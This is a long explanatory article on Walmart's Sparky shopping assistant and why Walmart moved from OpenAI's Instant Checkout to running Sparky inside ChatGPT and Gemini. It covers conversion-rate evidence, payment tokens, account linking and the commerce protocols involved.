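# Walmart's Sparky shopping assistant inside ChatGPT and Gemini

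## What are Sparky, Instant Checkout and shopping through a chatbot?

Sparky is an AI shopping assistant from the American retailer Walmart. Shoppers write to it in ordinary language, and it replies with advice and products they can buy. Walmart added it to its mobile app in June 2025, and since March 2026 it has also run inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. There it replaced Instant Checkout, an OpenAI feature that let people buy Walmart goods without opening Walmart's app or website. Walmart has announced a similar arrangement for Google's chatbot, Gemini. Walmart (2026) reported about 270 million customers a week, and OpenAI's launch notice for Instant Checkout, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), reported more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users.

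### Sparky in Walmart's own app

Sparky began as a smiling "Ask Sparky" button in the Walmart app. According to Walmart's launch statement, *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025), it could find items in any category, summarize customer reviews, compare products and answer questions about them. It could also look up information unrelated to Walmart's stock. A customer might ask which teams were playing that night and then buy a jersey, or check the weather at the beach and get a suggested outfit. A fair part of the statement described features Walmart had not built yet. Sparky would reorder household goods by itself, book services, and accept pictures, audio and video as well as text.

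Like ChatGPT and Gemini, Sparky runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text. About a week before the launch, Walmart (2025) explained that it had trained its own model on its retail data and could combine it with other models. It used these models to build agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little or no supervision. Each agent had a narrow job, such as comparing items or helping a shopper complete a purchase, because that approach had worked best in Walmart's early tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Walmart had four "super agents" that route requests to these specialist agents, and that Sparky was the one for shoppers. The retail data matter because a recommendation is of little use if the item is out of stock. Walmart (2025) said that Sparky recommends from what is in stock at that moment.

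Buying tyres shows how Sparky differs from an ordinary search box. Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of Walmart's AI products, gave investors this example on 4 March 2026 (*Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). Danker joined Walmart in 2025 after working at the grocery delivery company Instacart (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Walmart sells a lot of tyres because many of its large stores have a car service centre. Few people remember what size they need to search for, and Danker admitted to not knowing where to start. With Sparky, shoppers just write that they need tyres. Sparky asks what car they drive, whether they want one tyre or four, and whether they need them today or can wait until tomorrow. Shoppers who need them today see what the local store has in stock, and those who can wait get a few more choices.

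The shopper can answer all of those questions. The software works out the tyre size from the make of car, which the shopper can't do, and checks whether a particular store has that size in stock.

Much of what people ask Sparky is simpler than that. In January 2026, Danker told another audience of investors that customer service came first among the things Sparky did well (Walmart, *ICR Conference*, 2026). People used it when they couldn't find an order, wanted to return something, had received a broken item, or had ordered one of something but meant to order two. Since December 2025, Sparky has also been able to make suggestions without being asked. When a regular customer opens the app, it might offer to add their usual weekly items to the basket. Walmart had promised automatic reordering at launch, but Danker said that software that sends detergent before the bottle runs out was still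 to come.

Shoppers still added the vast majority of items to their baskets through the search box rather than Sparky, Danker said in Walmart's March transcript, and they used it for weekly groceries, with bananas, bread, milk and eggs near the top of the list. They used Sparky for some of that routine shopping too, but also for purchases like the tyres, or a charger for a particular phone, where they knew what they needed but not which product to buy.

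### Why sell inside someone else's chatbot?

Many purchases begin with a question that isn't about shopping. In the Walmart interview, Danker gave the example of someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini how to get a red wine stain out of a carpet and gets an answer that mentions a cleaning product. A retailer that waits for people to open its own app misses these shoppers. "Shopping can start anywhere now," Danker said in a statement to the news site Axios, quoted in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

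There is a little evidence for this from Walmart's first months of selling in ChatGPT. The two items people bought most often were vitamin supplements and protein supplements, rather than everyday groceries such as bananas and milk. Danker guessed that such a purchase started with a question about GLP-1s, a class of weight-loss drugs, and that advice on sleep, exercise and eating then led to protein. This is plausible, but it is only a guess. The ranking in Walmart's transcript came without sales volumes, and it doesn't show whether the same people would have bought the same protein powder from Walmart anyway.

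The industry calls this kind of shopping agentic commerce, a term people use loosely. When Walmart (2025) announced its deal with OpenAI, it described agentic commerce as AI that "learns, plans and predicts" to anticipate what customers need. In January 2026, Danker defined an agentic system as one that acts on the customer's behalf. By March, Danker counted AI agents working together on a task as agentic, and proposed a separate term, "robotic commerce", for a computer doing the shopping while the human steps back. Instant Checkout hardly qualifies as agentic under the stricter of these definitions. The technology news site The Stack called the label premature in *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT*, because a person still brought up the product and clicked to buy it.

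Agentic commerce, in the broad sense, is shopping in which an AI system helps find, choose or buy goods for a person. This sense is the most useful because it covers everything that Walmart, OpenAI and Google have tried. Cases can differ in how much the system does and whose system it is.

### Three ways from a chat to a sale

Suppose ChatGPT has just suggested a carpet cleaner that Walmart sells to the person with the stained carpet. What happens next depends on what Walmart and OpenAI have built.

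The oldest method is a link that takes the shopper out of the chat to Walmart's website, where they pay much as they would after a web search. Walmart then has the shopper's full attention and can show its own pages, prices and suggestions. But moving from one site to another is jarring. Danker complained that the first thing a visitor sees is usually a request to accept cookies.

Native checkout is a purchase that the shopper completes in the chatbot's own interface, without using the retailer's site, app or assistant. Instant Checkout was OpenAI's version. In OpenAI's launch description, a user asks a shopping question and ChatGPT shows relevant products from across the web. If a product's seller has joined the scheme, the user can tap "Buy" and confirm the order, delivery address and payment details. ChatGPT then sends the order to the seller through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open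 standard (a published set of technical rules that any company may adopt) that OpenAI wrote with the payments company Stripe. The seller accepts or declines the order, takes payment through its usual provider, ships the goods and handles any returns. It also pays OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. At launch, a user could buy only one item at a time.

OpenAI presented this as a good deal for shops, which would keep "full control of their payments, systems, and customer relationships". That was fair enough legally and practically, as the shop remained the seller and the customer knew whom to ask for a refund. But a customer relationship also involves the customer seeing the shop. Someone could buy the carpet cleaner this way, in Danker's words, "without ever visiting Walmart", and Walmart would have no page of its own on which to suggest a brush to go with it.

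An embedded assistant is a retailer's own assistant running inside another company's chatbot. ChatGPT still answers the question about the stain and decides whether to show a Walmart product. When the shopper taps that product, Sparky opens in a window within ChatGPT and handles the rest of the purchase, which ends in Walmart's own payment system, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky*. The handoff is the point where the chatbot passes the shopper to the retailer's assistant, and nearly everything after it is part of Walmart's product.

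Retailers compare such methods by their conversion rate, the share of people who see an item and then buy it. If 1,000 people see the carpet cleaner and 20 buy it, the rate is 2%. The measure is useful, but it counts a person who buys one bottle the same as a person who buys the bottle and a week's groceries. This limitation matters for Walmart. Danker told the Walmart audience in January that people very rarely buy a single item, and that one purchase often leads to a full basket.

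Advertising is also at stake. Retail media is advertising that a retailer sells to brands on its own site, app or assistant. For example, a maker of carpet cleaner pays Walmart to show its bottle near the top when somebody looks for one. Walmart can charge for this because it helps to choose which products customers see and in what order. In Instant Checkout, ChatGPT made that choice, and OpenAI said its product results were unsponsored, so Walmart had no place in the list to sell.

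A retailer that only fulfils orders can therefore lose three things to the chatbot: shoppers' habit of coming to it, control over which products they see, and the advertising income that depends on that control. Investors call this disintermediation, and they raised it with Danker at both conferences. Danker answered in January that with an embedded assistant, Walmart is "not receiving just orders" but receiving customers who are in the middle of placing an order.

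### The order of events

Walmart announced Sparky on 6 June 2025. OpenAI opened Instant Checkout on 29 September, at first for American sellers on the marketplace Etsy. On 14 October Walmart said that its own customers would soon be able to use it, and Axios' *Walmart taps OpenAI for "AI-first" shopping through ChatGPT* described the feature as "coming soon". Sales began in November 2025 with about 200,000 products, according to Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026). On 11 January 2026, while the pilot was still running, Walmart and Google published a plan for a shopping service that Walmart would build and run inside Gemini. Walmart's head of online commerce in the United States told Kang (2026) that customers could buy there "in the coming months". In March 2026 Walmart ended the Instant Checkout pilot, in which shoppers had bought at roughly a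 third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's website, and Sparky became available in ChatGPT, to paying subscribers first. On 21 October 2026 Walmart announced the Agent Gateway, a connection for AI agents that other firms make and customers send to shop for them, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). It also announced controls that let a customer cap what an agent spends, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

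## Why did Walmart give up checkout inside ChatGPT?

Walmart says that too few people bought, and that buying one item at a time was a poor way to shop. Daniel Danker gave both reasons in an interview published by WIRED on 18 March 2026, and called the experience "unsatisfying". The pilot's one well-known number comes from the same interview, a conversion rate a third as high as that of products sold through a link to Walmart's website. That number is weaker evidence than much of the coverage assumed. Danker's complaints about the design are more convincing, and they are easier to judge after following one order through the system.

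### One order, step by step

Suppose the shopper with the wine stain is buying the carpet cleaner for $12, including tax and delivery. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture* page divides the work among four parties: a buyer, an agent (here ChatGPT), a seller (Walmart) and a payment provider. When the shopper taps "Buy", ChatGPT opens a checkout session, a temporary record of the order, and sends Walmart the item and buyer details. Walmart checks its stock and calculates the price with any discount, tax and shipping. ChatGPT then shows the total and the delivery options. The shopper chooses a delivery option and confirms the address and card.

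Walmart now has to collect $12 without ChatGPT passing on the card details. The payment provider solves this with a token, a code that stands in for the card. Stripe calls its version a Shared Payment Token and ties each one to a particular merchant and basket total. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification also limits each token to one use and gives it a currency, an expiry time and a checkout session number. The maximum for the carpet cleaner would be 1,200, because the standard counts in cents. A thief who stole the token couldn't use it at another shop, for a more expensive purchase or after it expired.

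ChatGPT passes the token to Walmart, which charges it, pays the sales tax and ships the cleaner.

Walmart did most of the work in this arrangement, but ChatGPT displayed the checkout screen. Walmart's website shows everything in the shopper's basket on the page before payment, while ChatGPT showed only a single product, the total and a button.

The one-item limit came from the version of Instant Checkout that OpenAI launched, not from the payment design. The protocol's documentation describes sessions that hold "items", in the plural, and a token with a spending limit can cover several items as easily as one. OpenAI said in September 2025 that baskets with several items would come next, but Danker was still complaining about the limit six months later.

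### OpenAI's fee

The size of the "small fee" that sellers paid on each sale was not published at first. OpenAI would refund the fee if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. A figure came out in January 2026 for merchants who run their online shops on software from the Canadian company Shopify. A Shopify spokesperson confirmed that they would pay OpenAI 4% from 26 January, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. On the carpet cleaner, that would be 48 cents. Choudhary (2026) noted in *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* that this came on top of Shopify's usual charges.

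The 4% fee is less than the 15% that Amazon typically takes from independent sellers on its site, according to Marketplace Pulse. Chris Jones, a payments consultant, told Choudhary that 4% was about what small American merchants already paid to process cards. But merchants would pay the 4% on top of those card costs, and Google and Microsoft weren't yet charging for sales through their assistants.

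Total Retail's *Walmart Teams With OpenAI for Direct Purchases Within ChatGPT* reported that Walmart did not disclose the financial terms of its own deal. A retailer of its size might well have negotiated a lower rate than a small Shopify shop. The fee may have made Walmart less keen on Instant Checkout, though it isn't among Danker's reported reasons. It's a poor explanation for the low conversion rate, since OpenAI said the fee didn't affect the prices shoppers saw.

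### What Walmart put on sale

Transport Topics' *Walmart Partners With OpenAI to Power ChatGPT Shopping* carried an October 2025 interview in which Danker said the planned selection included clothes, entertainment, packaged food and other goods from Walmart and its warehouse chain Sam's Club, as well as products from outside sellers. Walmart left out fresh food, partly because people buy much the same fresh food every week.

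Shoppers in the pilot could buy about 200,000 products without leaving the chat. Danker put Walmart's full range at half a billion items in Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), so the pilot covered roughly one Walmart product in 2,500.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that car products, beauty, home management, hardware and tools together made up more than half of the orders. Apart from the vitamin and protein supplements that topped the list of what sold, the successful products tended to cost enough to avoid Walmart's extra charges for shipping or small baskets.

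The same article dates the start of the pilot to November 2024, a year too early. It also calls Walmart one of OpenAI's original partners, but Walmart announced its deal two weeks after OpenAI's launch. The pilot ran for less than five months.

### Danker's diagnosis

Danker's main complaint was the limit of one item per order. People worried that paying for each item separately would get them "five boxes" instead of one.

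The limit also clashed with how Walmart's regular customers shop. In Danker's example, someone adds peanut butter to the basket in the app one day and aluminium foil the next, then a birthday gift on the website the evening before paying for everything together. Instant Checkout purchases were separate from that basket. In October 2025, the plan was for customers' Walmart accounts to link to ChatGPT automatically, but any linking that happened evidently didn't include the basket.

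Instant Checkout also sold televisions by themselves, whereas a shop assistant or a decent product page would remind the customer to buy an HDMI cable to connect the television to other devices. Customers found out they needed the cable while setting up the television.

These criticisms are all sensible, but not all of them explain a low conversion rate. A customer who forgets the cable has still bought a television, so the visit counts as a sale. Walmart loses only the cable sale and perhaps some goodwill. The fear of receiving five boxes is a better explanation because it could stop someone from buying at all.

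The half-filled basket could stop people from buying too, but not those who have never shopped online at Walmart, because they have no basket there. Danker also told WIRED that ChatGPT was bringing Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines, partly because heavy ChatGPT users tend not to be typical Walmart shoppers. It's hard to say how much of the problem the basket explains without knowing how many of the pilot's shoppers were new.

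Danker isn't a neutral witness either, since running Sparky gave him an incentive to find faults in Instant Checkout that Sparky would fix. But OpenAI's launch notice confirms the one-item limit, and Walmart wasn't alone in being disappointed. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) reports that several people involved with Instant Checkout said it didn't drive sales.

### The threefold gap

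Danker's number compares the items in the pilot, which ChatGPT users could buy without leaving the chat, with products they could buy only by clicking through to Walmart's website.

Goodwin concluded in *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* that moving checkout into the chat "reduced conversion rates by about 66%". The comparison doesn't establish this, because the two groups contained different products that weren't randomly assigned, so they may have differed in more than where checkout happened.

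Some products sell more readily than others wherever they are on sale. Suppose that checkout makes no difference at all, and that each product converts at the same rate in the chat as on the website. Suppose too that 80% of the people who see an in-chat item see a slow seller, which 0.5% of them buy, and the other 20% see a fast seller, which 3% of them buy. Everyone in the click-out group sees fast sellers. These numbers are invented, but they show what the mix of products can do:

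| Products | People shown an item | Conversion rate | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-chat, slow sellers | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| In-chat, fast sellers | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| In-chat, all | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Click-out, all | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

The in-chat group does three times worse even though the checkout does no harm. If Walmart had instead picked the products that were easiest to sell for the pilot, a fair comparison would make in-chat checkout look even worse than Danker's figure does.

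How Walmart counted people also matters. Suppose 1,000 people see a carpet cleaner with a "Buy" button and 10 buy it, a rate of 1%. Another 1,000 see a cleaner with a link, 300 click, and 9 buy. That is 3% of those who clicked but only 0.9% of those who saw the product. People who click have already shown some interest, so a rate based on clicks will nearly always look better. Neither PPC Land nor Goodwin reports which method Walmart used.

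Sales values are missing too. Ten people who each spend $60 bring in more than thirty who each spend $15. The in-chat bestsellers were often expensive enough to avoid the small-basket charge, which might have made up for some of the lost sales. But people who reached the website could buy many items at once. Danker also gave no sample sizes, though for a retailer as large as Walmart, chance is probably the smallest of these problems.

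A fair test would randomly show half of the shoppers a "Buy" button for a product and the other half a link to the same product. It would count everything each group bought from Walmart over the following week or so, including a cleaner that someone saw in ChatGPT on Monday and added to their grocery order on Thursday. The reports of the interview don't mention such a test.

A threefold gap is still large. Given that gap and Modern Retail's sources, Instant Checkout probably did sell poorly, but we can't tell from the gap how much of the shortfall came from the checkout.

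### Other reasons people might not have bought

PPC Land suggested that people didn't trust a chatbot with their money. This is plausible. The one-time token is a good safeguard, but it's invisible to shoppers, who just see a chat window asking them to confirm a card payment.

Shipping and small-basket charges are a more mundane explanation, with slightly more evidence behind it. Suppose delivery adds $7 to the price of a $12 bottle. On Walmart's website, the shopper can add other things they need until the charge is waived. In ChatGPT, they could only pay it or abandon the purchase. The charges were therefore partly another result of the one-item limit.

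If distrust was the main problem, people should have been most reluctant to buy expensive items, where they had more to lose, whereas if the charges were the main problem, cheap items should have done worst. The successful items tended to be those that cost enough to avoid the charges. This is only a hint that the charges mattered more, because a list of bestsellers doesn't show how many people saw each product and decided against it.

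The narrow range may also have put people off. Someone who wants a larger bottle of carpet cleaner, or one for wool carpets, can usually find it easily on Walmart's site, but it might not have been among the 200,000 products that ChatGPT could sell. In an October 2025 analysis cited by PPC Land, independent analyst Andrew Lipsman wrote that one obstacle to AI shopping agents is that shoppers want to see their options before deciding.

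Instant Checkout may also have been unfinished. OpenAI had promised larger baskets, and in a March 2026 statement quoted by Retail Dive, it conceded that the first version lacked flexibility. A later version might have sold more. But Meta had already given up a similar feature that didn't involve a chatbot. By August 2025, according to PPC Land, it had phased out checkout inside Facebook and Instagram and sent shoppers back to merchants' own websites, saying that this gave businesses more control. So some of Walmart's trouble may come from selling through another company's checkout, whether or not AI is involved.

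### How ChatGPT's visitors behave on shop websites

Danker compared people who used in-chat checkout with those who clicked through to Walmart. There is much better evidence about click-through visitors in general than about in-chat checkout, and it suggests that they didn't set an especially high standard.

Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *Frontiers: ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, studied 973 shopping websites with combined annual revenue of about $20 billion. In their data, which ran from August 2024 to July 2025, people who arrived from ChatGPT made just over 50,000 purchases. Their main analysis used the last six months, when the sites had about 4.1 million visits from ChatGPT and around 1.1% of these ended in a purchase.

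That percentage means little by itself, since a site selling socks will sell to a larger share of its visitors than one selling sofas. Kaiser and Schulze used a statistical model that allowed for differences between websites, devices and months. ChatGPT's visitors bought less often than those from almost every other source. Visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than ChatGPT's, and those from affiliates, which are sites that earn a commission for sending customers, were 86% more likely. Only visitors from paid social media adverts were less likely to buy than ChatGPT's, by 53%.

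The gap with unpaid search is the least certain of these results. It was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses, including one that used only the last three months of data. Visitors from ChatGPT became more likely to buy over the year, although they spent less per order. In three of the four forecasting models, their conversion rate approached that of unpaid search within another year but did not reach it.

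Other studies are much more favourable to ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze cite one of 100 websites by the analytics company ThoughtMetric, which found that 6.7% of visitors from chatbots bought something, against 3.9% of those from unpaid search. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found corresponding rates of 15.9% and 1.8%, but on a single website. Adobe found that chatbot visitors to American retailers were 9% less likely to buy than other visitors. Kaiser and Schulze's own study deserves the most weight because it covers far more sites and adjusts for the differences between them. One of the two worked for Grips Intelligence, which supplied the data, and they state that the company had no role in the design or the findings.

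The study can't show whether people dislike paying inside a chat. Its data end in early August 2025, almost two months before Instant Checkout existed, and all of its shoppers paid on the shops' own websites. Kaiser and Schulze mention distrust and privacy worries as possible reasons for the low conversion rate, but they can't separate these from other causes with their data. They also credit each sale to the last link the shopper followed. Someone who gets advice from ChatGPT and types in the shop's address the next day counts as a direct visitor, so the study understates how much ChatGPT contributes to sales.

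If Walmart's visitors were anything like those on the other 973 sites in the study, people who clicked through from ChatGPT were only middling customers, and by Danker's figure the in-chat products did three times worse than that. The study also suggests that comparing one set of Walmart's products with another can easily mislead, because the type of product makes a large difference. ChatGPT's visitors were more likely to buy than those from unpaid search, email or direct visits on websites selling complicated things, such as vehicles or industrial equipment. They compared much less well on sites with simpler products.

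The pilot's orders partly fit this pattern. Car products, hardware and tools, which people tend to want advice about, were among the best-selling categories. Vitamins fit less well, though people may have bought them after a conversation about weight-loss drugs.

### A first step from the beginning

Poor sales probably weren't the only reason for the change, because Walmart had never treated Instant Checkout as permanent. In January 2026, David Guggina, then head of Walmart's online business in the United States, told Kang that the ChatGPT deal was in its "very early days". On 4 March, two weeks before WIRED published the conversion figure, Danker called native checkout "the most rudimentary version" of shopping in a chatbot and told investors that it would be gone within a month. OpenAI was also retreating from it.

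The clearest sign came even earlier, in Walmart's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 20 November 2025. Doug McMillon, then the chief executive, told investors that the partnership "starts relatively simplistically with the checkout process" and would become more immersive and better integrated. The pilot was in its first month, so Walmart can't have had much conversion data.

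## How does Sparky work inside ChatGPT and Gemini?

Walmart launched an app inside ChatGPT on 24 March 2026, delivering the closer integration that McMillon had promised investors. Retail Dive reported that Sparky runs the app, though OpenAI's announcement, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), doesn't mention Sparky.

The fullest description of how it works comes from Danker's talk to investors on 4 March, almost three weeks earlier. Danker was describing a plan, most of which later reports confirm. Although Danker said Walmart had "recently launched Sparky inside of ChatGPT", the Walmart transcript shows that shoppers were still using native checkout at that point, and Danker described the Sparky version in the future tense.

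### From a health question to a protein supplement

Someone who has just started taking a GLP-1 drug asks ChatGPT what they need to know. Danker suspected that questions like this led to the pilot's protein sales. ChatGPT advises the user to eat more protein and shows some supplements, including one from Walmart. Sparky isn't involved yet.

When the shopper taps the Walmart supplement, Sparky takes over in a window inside the chat. Shoppers have to log in the first time they use Sparky in ChatGPT, according to Shopifreaks' *Walmart makes a second attempt at shopping with OpenAI*. Walmart can then find their basket. If it already holds milk and bread from earlier in the week, Walmart adds the supplement to the same order. Walmart also checks whether the shopper is a paying member, since membership affects fees and prices.

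Sparky then suggests other things to buy, which for a protein supplement might include a shaker bottle. The shopper can pay through Walmart's system without leaving ChatGPT. They can also close the window and finish the order in the Walmart app a day later, because the supplement will still be in the basket.

OpenAI confirmed at launch that the app supported account linking, loyalty benefits and Walmart payments. The evidence for the suggestions and the next-day purchase comes from Danker's preview, though a shared basket would naturally make that purchase possible.

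This process has more steps for a first-time buyer than Instant Checkout, which needed only an address and a card. Someone who has never used Walmart online has to open an account, which may not seem worthwhile for a single tub of protein powder. A regular Walmart customer only has to sign in once and gets a better shopping experience.

### How an app runs inside ChatGPT

Companies build apps for ChatGPT with the Apps SDK, a toolkit that OpenAI released in October 2025. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic published MCP in 2024, and many of its competitors have since adopted it.

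Under MCP, a company runs a server that offers tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it needs. A shop might offer a tool for searching its products, which needs a search phrase and perhaps a maximum price. ChatGPT's language model reads the descriptions. When a user's request fits one of them, the model writes a message with the inputs filled in, such as "protein powder" and "$30". ChatGPT sends this message to the shop's server, which runs the search and returns the results.

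A basic MCP tool returns only data, which the chatbot usually turns into text. The Apps SDK also lets the server supply a small web page, which ChatGPT displays in a frame within the conversation, so a retailer can show its own pictures, buttons and basket there. The page can also call the retailer's tools directly. When a shopper taps "Add to basket", the request can go to the retailer's server without ChatGPT's model having to interpret it.

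Unlike with Instant Checkout, the retailer designs what appears in the frame and can change it. Walmart can also make Sparky look more like the chatbot it appears in. Danker told WIRED that Sparky could take on "slight tweaks to the look and feel", as PPC Land reported.

ChatGPT gets information about products like the supplement separately from the frame. OpenAI uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the standard behind Instant Checkout, for this. Merchants can now use the protocol to send OpenAI their product lists and promotions, whether or not they have an app.

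### What signing in passes on

ChatGPT apps link accounts through OAuth, the usual standard for connecting accounts between two services. The shopper signs in on a page that the retailer controls, so ChatGPT never receives the password. The retailer's system then issues an access token, a code that ChatGPT stores and attaches to later requests. This token represents a signed-in customer, whereas the payment token in Instant Checkout represented a card. The retailer can limit what the access token allows and can cancel it.

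The token lets Walmart's server look up the person's account, though it holds little useful information itself. In its January announcement about Gemini, Walmart said linking would allow suggestions based on past online and in-store purchases, orders that include whatever is already in the basket, and membership benefits. Danker described the same features for ChatGPT. Most of the purchase history can stay with Walmart, since Sparky can use it there and show only the resulting suggestions.

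In a later feature of Walmart's own app, Sparky uses a shopper's account to help turn a photo of a handwritten list into a basket. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Walmart's example, a holiday list of nine items that came to $64.21. Sparky needed the account to identify the customer's usual store, a branch in Rogers, Arkansas, and the rubbish bags they had bought before. It found that those bags were out of stock, and it chose products for the items the customer had never bought.

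Purchase history also helps Sparky time its suggestions. Danker gave investors the example of a customer who replaces laundry detergent every 56 days. On day 53, Sparky can offer to add some to the basket. In Walmart's *ICR Conference 2026 Transcript* (2026), Danker said the system could also guess a household's size from how much milk it buys, and use that to estimate how fast it goes through detergent. It could also infer from flour, milk and eggs that someone is making pancakes, and recommend whatever else they need.

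All of this works best for people who already shop at Walmart. Account linking helps new customers least, because they have no favourite products on record, no half-filled basket and no membership. Yet Walmart has the most to gain from winning these customers, and ChatGPT appeals to it partly because it brings them in. Danker expected Walmart to know most people arriving from ChatGPT already, at least from its stores.

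### One basket in three places

Basket synchronisation gives a shopper a single basket across Walmart's app, its website and ChatGPT. The natural way to do this is to store the basket with the shopper's account on Walmart's servers, so that each place shows the same basket and sends back any changes. If the shopper adds a supplement in ChatGPT and removes bread in the app, both changes appear on the website.

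This deals with the main complaint about Instant Checkout. It probably also helps with delivery charges, because groceries already in the basket can bring an order for a cheap supplement over the minimum.

Items that a customer pays for together may well arrive separately if, for example, milk comes from the local store and a supplement comes from an outside seller. Danker told investors that a typical large Walmart store stocks between 150,000 and 180,000 items, and outside sellers on the company's online marketplace supply most of the rest of its range.

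Combining everything could also be a nuisance. Danker said that Walmart would "bundle those into the same order", meaning the protein powder and the items already in the basket. That suits someone who has finished their weekly shop, but someone who is only halfway through and wants the protein powder tomorrow needs an easy way to hold the rest back.

### Sparky's models and their faults

Walmart chooses the AI models that Sparky uses, even when Sparky runs inside ChatGPT. Danker told WIRED, according to PPC Land, that Sparky runs on open-source models as well as models that Walmart trained on its own retail data. Walmart sends different questions to different models "because we find that the quality of answers differs".

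Danker gave no examples, but this might help with different kinds of questions. Many models can answer a general question such as "What is the difference between whey and pea protein?", but "Which of these can I collect this afternoon?" depends on local stock, so a model that draws on Walmart's product data should handle it better. Walmart can also replace one model without rebuilding the whole assistant.

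Shoppers may notice the conversation style change when Sparky takes over. Danker told investors that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to prolong a conversation and offer to make a graph or a PDF at the end of an answer. Walmart designed Sparky to solve the shopper's problem and then end the conversation.

The two assistants also need to share enough context. If the shopper has told ChatGPT that they can't digest lactose, but the handoff carries only the product they tapped, Sparky might suggest a whey powder, which contains lactose. Danker didn't tell investors how much of the conversation Sparky would receive. Passing on more of it would improve the suggestions, but in this case Walmart would also learn about a weight-loss drug.

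Sparky had more basic faults when it launched in ChatGPT. Danker admitted to WIRED that it was slow and gave weak answers often enough for some people to dismiss it as unreliable. This admission is more persuasive than most of what Danker said about Sparky, because executives have little reason to exaggerate their own product's faults. But Danker gave no numbers, so it's unclear how slow Sparky was or how many of its answers were poor.

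These faults probably matter more in ChatGPT than in Walmart's app. A customer who loses patience with Sparky in the app can use the search box instead. In ChatGPT, Sparky appears right after an answer from one of the best chatbots, and may seem worse by comparison.

For the rest of 2026, Walmart planned to make Sparky more proactive, teach it more about individual customers and improve its knowledge of departments such as pharmacy. Danker told investors that the team studied customers' questions to find which ones Sparky answered badly. On 30 October, Walmart announced six new features, including support for handwritten lists, product advice based on a photo of a stain, and conversations in Spanish and French. Rijo noted that the announcement contained no usage figures. It covered Sparky in Walmart's app, website and stores, so the new features may not work in ChatGPT. They also don't necessarily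 make Sparky faster or more accurate.

### Google's common standard

Walmart's arrangement with Gemini uses different technology from the one with ChatGPT, and its launch is much less certain. Under the January 2026 plan, Walmart's shopping service would connect to Gemini through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google developed with several retailers.

UCP reduces the number of connections that retailers and AI assistants need. If five retailers each want to sell through four assistants, and every pair needs its own connection, 20 connections have to be built and maintained. With a common standard, each company builds its side once, for a total of nine implementations. PPC Land described UCP as a shared technical layer between AI agents and a retailer's stock, prices and checkout. An assistant can request an item's availability, price and ordering instructions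 from any participating retailer and receive them in a form it can process.

The messages can use either of two common formats, REST or JSON-RPC. UCP also works with MCP and two newer standards, Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol. Agent2Agent lets AI agents from different companies pass work to each other, which is close to what Danker meant by Gemini and Sparky working together. The Agent Payments Protocol covers payments an agent makes for a person.

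Google's protocol doesn't determine whose checkout the shopper sees, because it can support native checkout for one retailer and an embedded assistant for another. In March 2026, the clothing retailer Gap announced that people would be able to use the protocol to buy its products directly within Gemini, Axios reported. Walmart planned to use the same protocol to put its own shopping environment inside Gemini.

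### From the January plan to Sparky in Gemini

The January announcement didn't mention Sparky, and some coverage made the plan sound like another Instant Checkout. Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026) described customers finding products, filling a basket and buying without leaving the chat. Kang (2026), in *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini*, wrote that customers would buy directly on Gemini while Walmart handled the orders.

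Two days after the announcement, Danker told investors that when Gemini recommends a television or a stain remover, it "calls up our agent", and that they could imagine "a window inside of Gemini". Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* quoted these remarks and identified the agent as Sparky. In March, Danker told WIRED that Sparky would arrive in Gemini in April. The April version therefore seems to be part of the January plan rather than a second project.

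The plan covered clothes, packaged and household goods, entertainment and food from Walmart and Sam's Club, but Kang reported that fresh food, frozen food and marketplace items would be missing at first. Leaving out the marketplace excludes most of Walmart's products, but this matters less for everyday shopping because the most popular items are sold in its stores.

The exclusion of fresh food is harder to reconcile with the shared basket. Walmart said a linked order would include whatever the customer had already put in their basket, which often includes fresh food. Perhaps Gemini wouldn't recommend fresh food but would let customers buy what they had added in the Walmart app. Neither company explained this in January.

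It isn't clear whether Sparky ever launched in Gemini. PPC Land mistakenly wrote in March that Walmart had enabled purchases there on 11 January, when Walmart and Google had only shared "plans to launch" that day. Danker gave the April date in advance, and no launch has been confirmed since then.

Google's later announcements don't make this clear. In May, Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) presented a basket that holds goods from many shops. People can fill it while they search the web or chat with Gemini, then pay with Google Pay or transfer the items to a shop's own site. Google said some of these checkout features would be available "soon" at merchants including Walmart, and it planned to bring the basket to Search and the Gemini app in the United States that summer.

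Universal Cart belongs to Google, so a Walmart customer who uses it could have one basket at Google and another at Walmart. Paying for Walmart goods with Google Pay would be closer to Instant Checkout than to Sparky, although Walmart would still be the legal seller. Walmart could take part in Universal Cart without Sparky appearing in Gemini.

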